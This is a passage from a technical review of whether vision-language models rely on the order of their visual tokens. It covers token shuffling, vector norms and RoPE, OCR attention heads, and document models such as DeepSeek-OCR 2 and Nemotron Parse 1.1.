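Performance on general questions did not drop, as the bag-of-tokens view predicts, but the model became much worse at locating objects. The small drop in reading performance is less informative because LLaVA-1.5 reads text poorly even when the tokens are in their original order, and the decoder could still combine visual tokens while writing the answer.

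A function that ignores order must return the same result for 48 and 84, so it cannot recover the string from the set of tokens. A set of n different tokens has n! possible orders, and identifying the right one takes log₂ n! bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For example, the four one-digit tokens 1, 3, 5 and 7 can form 4! = 24 strings, so losing their order loses log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. Repeated digits reduce the loss. The digits of 3773 can form only six strings, so losing their order loses log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits.

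These figures treat every order as equally likely, which is seldom true of real text. The receipt's six tokens have 720 possible orders, but anyone who knows English can put TO with TAL and TA with X. The set does not show which number goes with which word, so it fits both "TOTAL 48, TAX 8" and "TOTAL 8, TAX 48". The first is more likely, because tax is normally smaller than the total.

Charts offer fewer such clues. A bar chart with five countries and five printed values allows 5! = 120 ways of matching the values to the countries, so losing the arrangement removes 6.9 bits of information. A model that had only the set would give the right value for a given country about one time in five.

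A model that ignores token order could still answer other chart questions after a shuffle. The highest value, the sum of all values and the gap between the highest and the lowest don't depend on where the numbers appear, provided that each number fits inside one token. The bag-of-tokens view therefore predicts that shuffling lowers ChartQA accuracy much more on questions that link a label to a value than on questions about extremes or totals. The latter might account for part of the ChartQA score that LLaVA-NeXT kept after the shuffle, but Lee and colleagues give only one score for the whole benchmark, so their results can't show whether they do.

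### Characters smaller than a token

A token shuffle moves whole tokens, so the letters inside each token stay in order. How much order a word can lose depends on how wide its letters are relative to a token. The table shows this for an eight-letter word in LLaVA-1.5, whose patches are 14 pixels wide. The calculation assumes that the word starts at the edge of a patch and that all its tokens differ.

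| Width of a letter | Letters per token | Tokens in the word | Possible orders | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 pixels | 1 | 8 | 40,320 | 15.3 |
| 7 pixels | 2 | 4 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 3.5 pixels | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |

If the view is correct, shuffling should reduce reading accuracy less for small print than for large print, until the print is too small for the encoder to resolve. Models that merge blocks of 2 by 2 patches should also lose less accuracy, because each of their tokens covers twice the width. Rendering the same words at several sizes and shuffling the tokens would be an easy way to test both predictions.

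Fan and colleagues have shown that a single token can hold a short string in order. They made 70 images in which one object or string exactly filled a single patch. The models could read "Fu", "Ty" and "Jack", but did much worse on strings such as "tT" and "gb", which the language model's vocabulary splits into several units. Only 40 of the images contained text, and a model might recognise a name as common as Jack without making out all four letters. Still, the result makes it likely that the set contains pieces of words as well as single characters.

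The argument also assumes that a token carries only the content of its patch. If the encoder also writes a row and a column into each vector, the set has members such as "TO, row 1, column 1", and the complete receipt can be recovered whatever order the tokens are in. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes most of the ordering information to the vision encoder, with a weaker mechanism in the language model. Shuffling would make a decoder that used only the tokens' contents fail on any text whose meaning depends on order, but it would not affect a decoder that could also read coordinates from the tokens. The measured losses on charts fall between these two outcomes.

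### One visual token instead of 576

Besides shuffling the visual tokens, Qi and colleagues retrained the model with fewer and fewer of them, from 576 down to one, and tested each version on GQA, POPE and CV-Bench 2D. The largest loss on any benchmark was 8.5 points. Even if that loss was on CV-Bench 2D, where LLaVA-1.5 scores lowest, the model kept 85% of its score.

A single token has no order, so a model that does nearly as well with one token as with 576 may not be using their arrangement, and may ignore layout in general. The benchmarks could equally explain the result, because guessing gets half of POPE's questions right and many of the relations in GQA follow from what the objects are. For example, a cup is usually on a table rather than under it.

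The second reading has more support. A model retrained with one token could have learned other ways of answering, so its score shows what the benchmark requires but is weak evidence of how the original model answered the same questions. The compression also preserves some information about layout. In a model of this size, a visual token consists of 4,096 numbers, which is enough to describe roughly where a few objects are. Shuffling did hurt LLaVA-1.5 on the synthetic benchmark that Cui and colleagues describe, which suggests that this model does not completely ignore layout.

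Both readings can be partly true. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, a controlled study of LLaVA variants, reports that current models do well on general benchmarks but remain unreliable on relative position, layout and counting. It attributes this weakness to CLIP-style encoders and the flattening of images into one-dimensional sequences. If models can score well on general benchmarks despite this weakness, steady scores after a shuffle are poor evidence of how a model handles layout.

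None of the three benchmarks in the compression study tests reading. When Oh and Kim pruned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even 64 tokens were far too few for reading.

### Long vectors and weak position signals

The encoder supplies information about layout and RoPE gives every token a position, so a decoder that neglects layout needs explaining. Qi and colleagues propose that visual tokens are too long. The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They found norms between 10 and 1,000 for visual tokens, compared with about 1 for text tokens. Their argument from long vectors to weak position signals goes as follows:

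1. A visual token is M times as long as a text token, where M is somewhere between 10 and 100 or so.
2. Its key vector is longer by the same factor. The score that a text token gives it, the product of query and key, can then be up to M times as large as the score for another text token.
3. Scores of this size would swamp the text, so training pushes them down. Qi and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the image received at most a fifth of the attention in most layers.
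4. Moving a token to another position rotates its key by some angle φ, which changes the attention weight by

$$
\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial \phi} = a_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial s_{ij}}{\partial \phi} - \sum_m a_{im}\frac{\partial s_{im}}{\partial \phi}\right).
$$

5. The weight a_ij multiplies the whole expression. Visual tokens have small weights, so a change of position has only a small effect on them.

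The second step fails for most current decoders. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, raise this objection in direct reply to Qi and colleagues. Decoders of the LLaMA type, including the Vicuna model in LLaVA-1.5, normalise each vector before they compute its query and key. The usual operation is

$$
\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 / D + \varepsilon}} \odot g,
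$$

where D is the number of entries in h, g is a learned scale for each entry, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If h becomes 40 times as long, the numerator and the square root both grow by a factor of 40 and the result is practically the same. A long visual token and a short one that point in the same direction therefore have the same query and the same key. RoPE is applied after this step, so it never operates on the extra length.

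The last step also has a gap, because it concerns the absolute size of an attention weight, while reading depends on which of two visual tokens receives more attention. The ratio of their weights is exp(s_ij − s_ik), which depends only on the difference between their scores. Training can lower all the scores for an image by the same amount, reducing the image's share of attention without changing this ratio. Position would lose its influence only if training also shrank the differences between the visual tokens' scores, and the derivation does not show that it does.

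Attention maps suggest that position has a considerable influence. Li and colleagues trained a LLaVA-style model without correcting the lengths and found that attention from text to image concentrated on the bottom of the picture, whether or not the relevant content was there. They attribute this to RoPE, which tends to favour nearby tokens. The bottom rows come last in raster order, so they are closest to the question. *From Bias to Balance* (2025) found that the vision encoder's output was stable wherever an object appeared, and suggests that the language model's position embeddings may cause the uneven treatment of image regions. Such a bias would be hard to explain if the model's position signals were largely suppressed.

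### Another way length could matter

The difference in length itself is real. Li and colleagues measured it at the decoder's input in four models:

| Model | Mean norm, visual tokens | Mean norm, text tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 6 |

They argue that length matters because of how a decoder updates its vectors. Each layer computes an update from the normalised vector and adds it to the original, unnormalised one. The size of the update does not depend on the length of the vector, so a long vector changes direction more slowly. If the update has length C and makes an angle φ with the vector h, it turns h by an angle θ, where

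$$
\tan\theta = \frac{C \sin\phi}{\lVert h \rVert + C\cos\phi}.
$$

An update of length 1 at a right angle to h turns an average text token in LLaVA-1.5 by 43 degrees and an average visual token by 1.4 degrees. Li and colleagues call this slowness "representational inertia". In their measurements, visual tokens changed more slowly from layer to layer than text tokens, and the gap was widest in the models with the longest visual token vectors.

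A token's norm alone evidently doesn't determine how quickly it changes. In Ovis 2.5, visual tokens have a mean norm of 64, compared with 1.38 for text, but the two kinds of token changed at almost the same rate. Ovis builds its visual tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary, and Li and colleagues suggest that this design reduces the inertia.

Fan and colleagues think the visual tokens' large norms are useful. They multiplied the projected visual tokens by 0.01, which would reduce the norm of an average LLaVA-1.5 token to about 0.4. The tokens then changed from layer to layer much as text tokens do, but the model understood images less well. They conclude that the projector gives visual tokens large norms so that they pass through the early layers almost unaltered. The experiment also supports the objection to Qi and colleagues' second step. Multiplying a vector by 0.01 hardly affects its first-layer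 query and key, so the loss in image understanding must come from the way updates add up.

Inertia could still weaken the effect of order among visual tokens. Any information passed from TO to TAL would be a small addition to a long vector, so the early layers would do little to join the two into a word. But the words of the question and answer have short vectors that update quickly, and RoPE fully affects their attention scores with visual tokens. The decoder could therefore use the order of the visual tokens when it writes the answer.

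### Retraining with shorter vectors

To test their explanation, Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with visual tokens scaled to match the vector length of text tokens. Another version also used features from intermediate layers of the vision encoder, which retain more local detail. They tested the models on their own synthetic benchmark, which asks about the colours and shapes of objects at absolute and relative positions.

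| Question category | LLaVA-1.5 | Normalised | Normalised, with intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, absolute | 79.6 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Colour, relative | 37.0 | 42.4 | 47.2 |
| Shape, absolute | 78.6 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Shape, relative | 34.4 | 32.8 | 40.8 |
| Shape and colour, absolute | 70.8 | 71.8 | 80.2 |
| Shape and colour, relative | 39.4 | 41.8 | 50.6 |
| Overall | 56.6 | 59.3 | 64.8 |

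Normalisation alone raised the overall score by 2.7 points. Most of the gain came from the two colour-only categories, and scores on relative questions about shape fell slightly. If stronger position signals had caused the gain, one would expect a more even improvement, especially on questions about relative position. The intermediate layers contributed twice as much as normalisation, and they change what each token contains, which is unrelated to its length.

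On the standard benchmarks, normalisation added 3.32 points on CV-Bench 2D, about half a point on GQA and VQAv2, and nothing on POPE. This ranking is consistent with the explanation, since CV-Bench 2D tests positions most directly. But the scores have no error ranges, and retraining alone can change a score by about a point.

The attention measurements are ambiguous. Qi and colleagues describe the original model's attention as diffuse and consider this a weakness. Normalisation raised entropy on CV-Bench 2D from 0.80 to 0.90, which means attention became more diffuse by their own measure, but they interpret the rise as a broader search for the relevant region. With intermediate layers added, entropy fell to 0.72 and accuracy on the synthetic questions rose further.

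Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment that included reading. They trained two LLaVA-style models, one with a 3-billion-parameter Llama decoder and one with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 decoder, and inserted a normalisation layer after the projector. The Llama model's OCRBench score rose from 40.7 to 45.6, and the Qwen model's from 47.0 to 47.6. The new layer also weakened the training signal to the vision encoder, and correcting this raised the Qwen model's score to 49.4.

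These gains can't be attributed to position signals alone, because the Llama model also improved from 45.2 to 53.2 on MMLU, a general knowledge test with no images. Better use of visual positions could not have produced that improvement, so normalisation must have improved training more broadly, which may also account for part of the gain in reading.

### Charts and the limits of suppression

LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision both score lower on ChartQA when their image tokens are shuffled, so long vectors do not completely suppress position signals in either model. If they did, the decoder could not use position, and shuffling would not lower scores on any benchmark.

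A weaker version of the explanation is compatible with the chart results. Position signals might be faint but still strong enough to link a label to the number beside it. Alternatively, the suppression might be specific to LLaVA-1.5, the model that Qi and colleagues studied, whose chart score was too low to be informative. The other two models may have learned to use position from the charts in their instruction data, despite the long vectors. Long vectors do not prevent reading, since Qwen2.5-VL has a wider gap in length than LLaVA-1.5 but reads documents far better. The comparison is rough, because Qwen2.5-VL also differs in its training and use of M-RoPE.

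Even the weaker version adds little to the explanation of the shuffle results. Within one model, photographs and charts pass through the same projector and decoder, and nothing suggests that charts produce much shorter visual tokens. The difference between the benchmarks more likely comes from the questions. Labeling an object requires only the set of tokens, while reading the value of a particular bar also requires their arrangement, so scores on photographs should stay steady under shuffling even if the decoder registers order perfectly well.

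Shuffling the visual tokens on ChartQA, in models with and without token normalisation, would directly test whether the length of the token vectors suppresses position signals. If it does, the normalised model should read charts better than the unnormalised one in raster order and lose more accuracy when its tokens are shuffled.

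## The view that the token sequence serves as the reading order

The bag-of-tokens view explains why shuffling has little effect on scores for photographs, but not how a decoder reads text. The decoder may use the token sequence as a guide. To transcribe a line, it must repeatedly find the visual token that comes next in the text. In raster order, this is usually the next token in the sequence, and the token directly below is one row-width later. A decoder could learn these regular steps in training, and a shuffle would make them useless.

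### How a decoder could find the next token

The simplest method uses distance alone. Suppose the decoder writes one text token for every visual token on a line. If it writes its t-th token from position b + t and needs the visual token at position a + t, the difference that enters the attention score is

$$
p_j - p_i = (a + t) - (b + t) = a - b.
$$

The t cancels, so the distance is the same along the whole line. Attention weighted toward this distance would move forward one visual token for each token written, regardless of the letters.

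Text tokens and visual tokens rarely advance at the same rate. An 80-character line across LLaVA-1.5's image covers 24 visual tokens, but at roughly four characters per text token the decoder writes only about 20, so the distance between the text token being written and the matching visual token changes by about four positions over the line. The decoder would have to use the content of the tokens to correct its place.

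Another method relies on content at every step. While the decoder processes the image, each visual token can take in information about the token before it, so the vector for TAL comes to include the information that TO precedes it. After writing TO, the decoder searches for the visual token that followed TO and finds TAL. Language models copy passages from a prompt in much this way. The method works despite a difference in pace, although a repeated word gives the search two possible matches. It also requires attention among the visual tokens. Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 without that attention, and it read almost as well as before, so that model can evidently read without this method.

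### Predictions for the receipt

The receipt from the first section has two rows, "TO, TAL, 48" and "TA, X, 8". The table shows how many slots forward or back the decoder must move to read the receipt in each order.

| Order of the tokens | Next token to the right | From the end of row 1 to the start of row 2 | Token directly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raster | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Shuffled (TAL, TA, 8, TO, 48, X) | −3 or +4 | −3 | −2 or +5 |
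| Fully reversed (8, X, TA, 48, TAL, TO) | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Reversed within rows (48, TAL, TO, 8, X, TA) | −1 | +5 | +3 |

Six tokens allow only a few different steps, so even the shuffled receipt looks fairly regular. With 576 tokens, a shuffle would produce hundreds of different steps with no pattern to learn, while the reversed sequences stay regular at any size.

A decoder that kept moving one slot forward would transcribe the shuffled receipt as a jumble of correct pieces. It would transcribe the fully reversed receipt from the last piece to the first, starting with the 8 at the bottom. If the tokens were reversed only within rows, it would transcribe the lines in the right order but each one backwards.

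Questions about values should produce equally specific errors. In the fully reversed sequence, 48 comes right after the two pieces of TAX, so a decoder that reads the number after a label as its value would give the tax as 48. In the sequence reversed within rows, 8 comes right after the two pieces of TOTAL, so the same decoder would give the total as 8. A decoder that ignored order would give the same answers for all four sequences.

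This view also predicts that a model fine-tuned on reversed sequences should learn to step backwards through the tokens and recover most of its accuracy, while fine-tuning on a new random shuffle for each image should help much less.

These effects are visible only if the score takes word order into account. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) trained and tested a model for blurred text with a bag-of-words score, which compares the words in a transcription with the correct words and ignores their order. An edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one string into another, penalises wrong order. If a token shuffle mainly disrupts how the model moves from one word to the next, the edit distance should get much worse, while the bag-of-words score should decline less.

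Little of the existing evidence tests these predictions. Lee and colleagues used only random shuffles. Cui and colleagues reversed tokens within rows, but they kept the original position numbers and did not test reading. AnchorPrune's small gain from restoring raster order fits the view but gives little indication of how much token order affects reading.

### Attention heads that follow text

More direct evidence comes from inside the decoder. Each layer computes attention in several parallel units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Researchers can record where a head attends while the model generates text, then switch the head off to test whether the model performs as well without it.

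Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, searched Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 for attention heads that locate text. They hid a number or a sentence in a long passage, rendered the passage as 2 to 12 images and asked the model for the hidden item. A head had a hit when the model wrote a correct token while the head's highest attention was on a patch showing part of the answer. A head counted as an "OCR head" if it had hits on more than 10% of the answer's tokens, both on average and in at least a tenth of 1,200 trials.

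They then switched off 20 heads at a time and compared the effect of losing OCR heads with that of losing random heads or retrieval heads, which copy information from text in the prompt. In the Natural Questions benchmark, the model reads ordinary text passages.

| Heads switched off | DocVQA, Qwen2-VL-7B | DocVQA, InternVL2-8B | Natural Questions, Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 39.1 | 58.0 |
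| 20 OCR heads | 59.7 | 24.2 | 56.8 |
| 20 retrieval heads | 67.1 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| 20 random heads | 75.1 | 38.3 | 57.3 |

The OCR heads matter for documents but very little for ordinary text. Switching off ten of them lowered Qwen2-VL's DocVQA score by 2.4 points, about as much as switching off ten random heads, so the remaining heads can apparently compensate up to a point.

Finding one hidden number is still a long way from following a line. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, traced attention through complete transcriptions. They used three models built for documents and 1,200 examples, divided equally into text, tables and formulas. For each token that a model wrote correctly, they identified the set E of visual tokens showing the corresponding characters. A head scored a hit at step t if

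$$
\arg\max_j A_t(j) \in E,
$$

where A_t(j) is the weight that the head gives to position j. The positions include the text written so far, so a head scores only when the right patch receives more attention than anything else in the model's input or output. A head that scores at step after step is following the transcription across the page.

Huangfu and colleagues selected the 20 best heads for each kind of material and switched them off on pages they had not used for the selection. Each cell gives the model's score when intact, without the 20 heads and, in brackets, without 20 random heads from the same layers. For text, the score is an edit distance, where 0 is perfect. For tables and formulas, 1 is perfect.

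| Material | GLM-OCR | MinerU2.5 | PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.033 → 0.337 (0.086) | 0.027 → 0.070 (0.026) | 0.021 → 0.621 (0.023) |
| Tables | 0.964 → 0.061 (0.932) | 0.977 → 0.512 (0.862) | 0.978 → 0.111 (0.950) |
| Formulas | 0.978 → 0.132 (0.962) | 0.982 → 0.528 (0.983) | 0.948 → 0.286 (0.925) |

The damage is severe almost everywhere except for text in MinerU2.5, where other heads must be able to take over. Huangfu and colleagues also switched off heads of this kind in Qwen2-VL-2B, a general model, and tested it on POPE's questions about objects. Accuracy fell by at most 0.56 points, not significantly more than when they switched off random heads. Reading therefore depends on these heads but object recognition does not, which matches the contrast between charts and photographs in the token shuffle.

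The heads tested on POPE are also retrieval heads. Of the 20 best OCR heads in Qwen2-VL-2B, between 13 and 17 were also among the 20 best retrieval heads, depending on the material, compared with about one expected by chance. This overlap is relevant to the sequence view because copying text means moving from each token to the next. If the same heads copy text from images, they may move through visual tokens in the same way.

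Baek and colleagues had concluded that OCR heads and retrieval heads are distinct. They divided the number of shared heads by the number of heads in either group, which gave 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B. This conflicts less with Huangfu and colleagues' finding than it seems to, because OCR heads outnumbered retrieval heads by 91% on average across the models Baek and colleagues tested. If that ratio holds for Qwen2-VL-7B, about three quarters of its retrieval heads are also OCR heads. The figure for InternVL2-8B was only 0.133, which is better evidence for separate groups. Huangfu and colleagues measured the overlap only in Qwen models, so it may not extend to others.

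Other experiments suggest that choosing a patch and reading it out are separable operations. Huangfu and colleagues made pairs of images that differed in a single character, such as a 3 in one and an 8 in the other. They kept the heads' attention from the first image but replaced the content from the character's patches with content from the second. In text, this moved the model's scores towards the other character by 4.48 on average, compared with 0.66 for random heads and almost nothing when they replaced content elsewhere in the image. The shift was too small to change the model's answer, so other parts of the model also contribute.

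In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by how strongly their output promoted the word printed on a photograph. Replacing the output of the top 10% with its average eliminated single-word reading in all four models tested, including a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. When Feucht and colleagues forced the same heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers". The heads evidently put into words whatever image patch they attend to.

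If reading works as these experiments suggest, a token shuffle should disrupt the choice of patch but leave the read-out intact. The choice of patch affects results even for a single character. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the vision encoder's output to identify Chinese characters camouflaged in pictures. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the classifiers scored 0.774 with exactly the tokens that covered the character, but 0.684 with an equal number of random tokens from the surrounding text area.

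None of these studies changed the order of the visual tokens. A head that attends to the correct patch could rely on distance in the token sequence, matching content, or row and column information inside the token. Repeating Huangfu and colleagues' trace with the tokens reversed would help separate these possibilities, since a head that relies on distance should attend to the wrong patches.

### Attending in a different order from the tokens

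A model can attend to the parts of an image in a different order from the one in which it received the tokens. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, studied this in Qwen3-VL-8B using comic strips of six panels side by side. They printed a random letter on each panel and asked the model for the letter on a given panel, such as the second. They then repeated the question but told the model to read the comic in reverse, so the correct answer became the letter on the second panel from the right.

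The researchers averaged the difference between the model's internal activations under the two prompts over 500 pairs. This gave a "read in reverse" direction, a vector they could add to the activations of any layer while using the ordinary prompt. Adding it in layers 20 to 28 of the model's 36 made the model count panels from the right, while adding it in other layers had no effect.

Gandikota and Bau built such a vector for each of the 720 orders of six panels. The vector for reverse order worked 91.3% of the time, while the others worked only about 40% of the time. Yet the model could follow all 720 orders when the prompt spelled them out. The researchers suggest that the model represents "reverse" as a single concept but works out other orders step by step as it writes.

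The special status of reverse order would be expected if the model moved forwards and backwards along a sequence. But the strip cannot show whether that sequence is the token sequence, because tokens further to the right on the page also come later within each row. Each panel's tokens are also split into eight separate runs, because a strip 256 pixels high gives eight rows of visual tokens in Qwen3-VL, and raster order crosses all six panels before it starts the next row. Attending to one panel therefore means repeatedly skipping the tokens of the other five.

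The model does this with a small share of its attention heads. Of its 1,152 heads, Gandikota and Bau identified 100 "gaze heads" whose attention moved from panel to panel as the model described the strip. When they prompted the model to describe the strip in reverse, the attention of the same heads moved from the last panel to the first, although the order of the input tokens had not changed. Forcing these heads to attend to a chosen panel made the model describe that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% for random heads.

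Qwen3-VL can therefore attend to regions of an image in an order unrelated to the token sequence, which rules out the strictest form of the sequence view for this model. Reading print requires more precision. An attention head that is off by one token is still inside the same comic panel, but in a line of numbers it would pick up the wrong digit. The model may move freely between large regions and still depend on regular steps within a line.

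The older models in the shuffling experiments may also have less control over where they attend. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which lost nearly half of its ChartQA score after the shuffle, the same procedure redirected the answer only 35.3% of the time, not far above the 26.7% for random heads. A decoder with little control over its attention might have to rely more on the token sequence, but one model is too few to establish a connection.

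### An encoder that rearranges the page

If the decoder uses the token sequence as a reading order, a better sequence should improve its reading. *DeepSeek-OCR 2*, a document model that Wei, Sun and Li released in January 2026, is built on this idea. They object that conventional models feed in visual tokens in raster order regardless of page layout, and they designed an encoder to arrange the information before the decoder receives it.

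The encoder works as follows:

1. A small network divides a page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and compresses them into 256 visual tokens.
2. A compact language model, Qwen2-0.5B, receives these tokens followed by 256 learnable queries. A learnable query is a vector that training has fixed and that starts out the same for every page. It collects information about the particular page through attention.
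3. The visual tokens attend to one another in both directions. Each query attends to all visual tokens, to itself and to the queries before it.
4. Only the outputs for the queries go on to the decoder. The encoder discards the outputs for the visual tokens.

For m visual tokens and m queries, the attention mask is

$$
M = \begin{bmatrix} \mathbf{1} & \mathbf{0} \\ \mathbf{1} & L \end{bmatrix},
$$

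where each block has m rows and m columns, 1 permits attention, 0 blocks it, and L has ones on and below its diagonal and zeros above. The top half covers the visual tokens, which cannot attend to the queries. The bottom half covers the queries.

Each query has access to the earlier ones, so it can in principle continue where they stopped. On the receipt, the first query might collect TO and the second TAL. On a page with two columns, the queries might cover the whole left column before starting on the right, and the decoder would receive the text in reading order. For larger pages, the model adds up to six detailed crops with 144 queries each, so the total ranges from 256 to 1,120 tokens.

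Each query is a weighted mixture of the whole view and need not represent a single patch, so the result is not necessarily a strict reordering of the patches. Wei and colleagues infer from the model's scores that the encoder rearranges the page, not from a record of which patches each query drew on.

They tested the model on OmniDocBench v1.5, a set of 1,355 pages in Chinese and English. The overall score rose from 87.36 for the original DeepSeek-OCR to 91.09, a gain of 3.73 points (which they give as 3.73%). The edit distance that measures errors in the order of the page's elements fell by a third, from 0.085 to 0.057. The next table gives results by type of document, and lower values are better in both columns.

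| Type of document | Reading-order error | Text error |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.089 → 0.035 | 0.145 → 0.068 |
| Colourful textbooks | 0.125 → 0.066 | 0.130 → 0.053 |
| Exam papers | 0.083 → 0.048 | 0.074 → 0.047 |
| Academic papers | 0.021 → 0.013 | 0.028 → 0.013 |
| Research reports | 0.016 → 0.011 | 0.015 → 0.008 |
| Books | 0.040 → 0.027 | 0.022 → 0.033 |
| Newspapers | 0.217 → 0.176 | 0.131 → 0.139 |
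| Magazines | 0.101 → 0.100 | 0.049 → 0.026 |

Results for books and newspapers best support the idea. Their reading order improved although their text became slightly less accurate, so better character recognition cannot be the whole explanation. Results for magazines are evidence against it, because their reading-order error hardly changed even though their pages often have several columns and scattered boxes, which are layouts that rearrangement should help.

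The gain cannot be attributed to ordering alone, because Wei and colleagues also changed the encoder, replacing a 300-million-parameter CLIP network with a 500-million-parameter language model. They also rebalanced the training data and merged some layout labels, though they consider these differences minor. The new encoder's training on text could have raised the scores without any change of order, especially since *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) found that the original DeepSeek-OCR could hardly read random text.

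Two controls that Wei and colleagues do not report would separate these causes. The first keeps the new encoder but trains the decoder on its visual-token outputs in raster order. The second shuffles the finished queries before they enter the decoder. Shuffling should hurt performance if the order of the queries matters, but not if each query already contains enough information about its place on the page.

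### Columns and tables

The main objection to the sequence view is that raster order is the wrong reading order for many pages. In a two-column article, a decoder that always took the next token would read across the gap and mix two unrelated sentences. In a table with several lines of text in each cell, it would mix text from adjacent cells.

Current models mostly avoid these mistakes. Wei and colleagues list reading-order errors for other models that transcribe a page in one pass. The error for dots.ocr is 0.053, slightly lower than for DeepSeek-OCR 2, and the error for Qwen3-VL-235B is 0.068. These results show that a model can put a complicated page in order without an encoder that rearranges the visual tokens. They do not show that raster order is as good as any other, because both models use more than 6,000 visual tokens per page, at least five times as many as DeepSeek-OCR 2.

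A defender of the view can reply that the steps only have to be regular. Let a page be W tokens wide and a column of text w tokens wide. The step from the end of one line in the column to the start of the next is then

$$
W - w + 1.
$$

In LLaVA-1.5, where W = 24, reading a column 11 tokens wide requires a step of 14 tokens at the end of every line. The only irregular step is the jump from the bottom of the left column to the top of the right. Tables and charts work similarly. A value directly above the name of its bar is a multiple of 24 places away from it in the sequence. On this reading, raster order preserves the layout of the page because every direction corresponds to a fixed distance in the sequence, and shuffling the tokens destroys that correspondence.

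The objection does not rule out this version of the view, which still explains the losses on charts but requires more of the decoder. The decoder has to detect where a column ends, which the sequence does not mark. It also needs the width of the page in tokens. LLaVA-1.5 always has 24 tokens per row, but in the Qwen models the number varies with the shape of the image, so the distance to the token below differs between pages. The Qwen models get row and column numbers from M-RoPE, though, so they would not need to count places in the sequence.

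The view depends less on the sequence the more it relies on a map, because row and column numbers could provide the same map, as could coordinates that the vision encoder encodes in the tokens. Even this version would be hard to reconcile with a decoder that read well without any position numbers for its visual tokens, because that decoder would have no numbered distances to learn.

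## The view that position is already inside the tokens

Nemotron Parse 1.1, a document model that NVIDIA released in November 2025, reads pages with a decoder that has no position embeddings. Its design implies that shuffling the visual tokens would not change the transcription, so reading text in an image does not always require an ordered sequence.

The tokens themselves may also carry position. If enough of the vision encoder's position information survives in them, a decoder could reconstruct a page from shuffled tokens. On this view, the decoder could have learned to take position from the tokens but instead learned to take it from their sequence, which was always in raster order during training. That would explain why the chart scores fall after a token shuffle.

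### Why cross-attention ignores order

LLaVA puts visual tokens and words into one sequence. An older design keeps them apart. The decoder's own sequence then contains only text, and in each layer the text tokens attend first to one another and then, in a separate step called cross-attention, to the encoder's outputs. For a text token with query q and encoder outputs z₁ to z_n, this step gives

$$
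c(q) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(q^{\top} W_K z_j / \sqrt{d}\right) W_V z_j}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp\left(q^{\top} W_K z_m / \sqrt{d}\right)},
$$

where W_K and W_V are learned matrices that turn an encoder output into a key and a value. Each term in the two sums depends on only one encoder output. Shuffling the outputs changes the order of the terms but not which terms there are, so both sums stay the same, and so does c(q).

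The whole transcription is then unchanged too:

1. In the first layer, the text tokens attend to one another. The image plays no part, so the shuffle has no effect.
2. Cross-attention gives every text token the same c(q) as before.
3. The other operations in the layer treat each text token separately. The second layer therefore receives the same input as before, and the argument repeats for every later layer.
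4. The decoder ends up with the same probabilities for the next text token and picks the same one. The text so far is then the same, so the following token is too, and so on to the end of the page.

In practice, a computer that adds numbers in a different order may get slightly different last digits, so the equality holds up to rounding.

The proof allows position embeddings on the text tokens but requires that the decoder add none to the keys. If the decoder adds a vector e_j to the encoder output in slot j, the shuffle pairs each output with a different vector and the sums change. The proof also requires the shuffle to come after any layer that mixes neighbouring patches, such as a convolution. Donut, TrOCR and Nougat, three earlier OCR models, also combine an image encoder with a cross-attending text decoder, so the proof covers each one whose decoder adds no positions to the keys.

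### How Nemotron Parse reads a page

*NVIDIA Nemotron-Parse 1.1* (2025) describes an 885-million-parameter model that transcribes a page, labels each block of text and gives the coordinates of its bounding box. The encoder cuts the page into 16-pixel patches, and a convolution merges every four side-by-side patches into one. A page of 1,648 by 2,048 pixels becomes one summary token and 3,200 visual tokens, each covering a strip 64 pixels wide and 16 high. The decoder is a ten-layer version of the translation model mBART. NVIDIA trained it without position embeddings and found its accuracy "comparable" to that of models with them, but published no scores for this comparison.

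The code in the *nemotron parse* module of vLLM, an open-source library for running language models, confirms that the image enters through cross-attention. The merging convolution is part of the encoder, so it runs before the tokens would be shuffled. The decoder passes the text and the encoder's outputs to the cross-attention step, but no position numbers. Unless that step adds position numbers internally, the proof applies, and shuffling all 3,201 tokens would not change any transcription.

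The model reads well. The table gives edit distances (lower is better) on the English pages of OmniDocBench v1.0. NVIDIA took the other models' results from the paper on the original DeepSeek-OCR.

| Model | Visual tokens | Text error | Reading-order error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Parse 1.1 | 3,201 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| Nemotron Parse 1.1-TC | 833 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3,949 | 0.092 | 0.106 |
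| InternVL3-78B | 6,790 | 0.117 | 0.095 |
| dots.ocr at 200 dpi | 5,545 | 0.032 | 0.040 |

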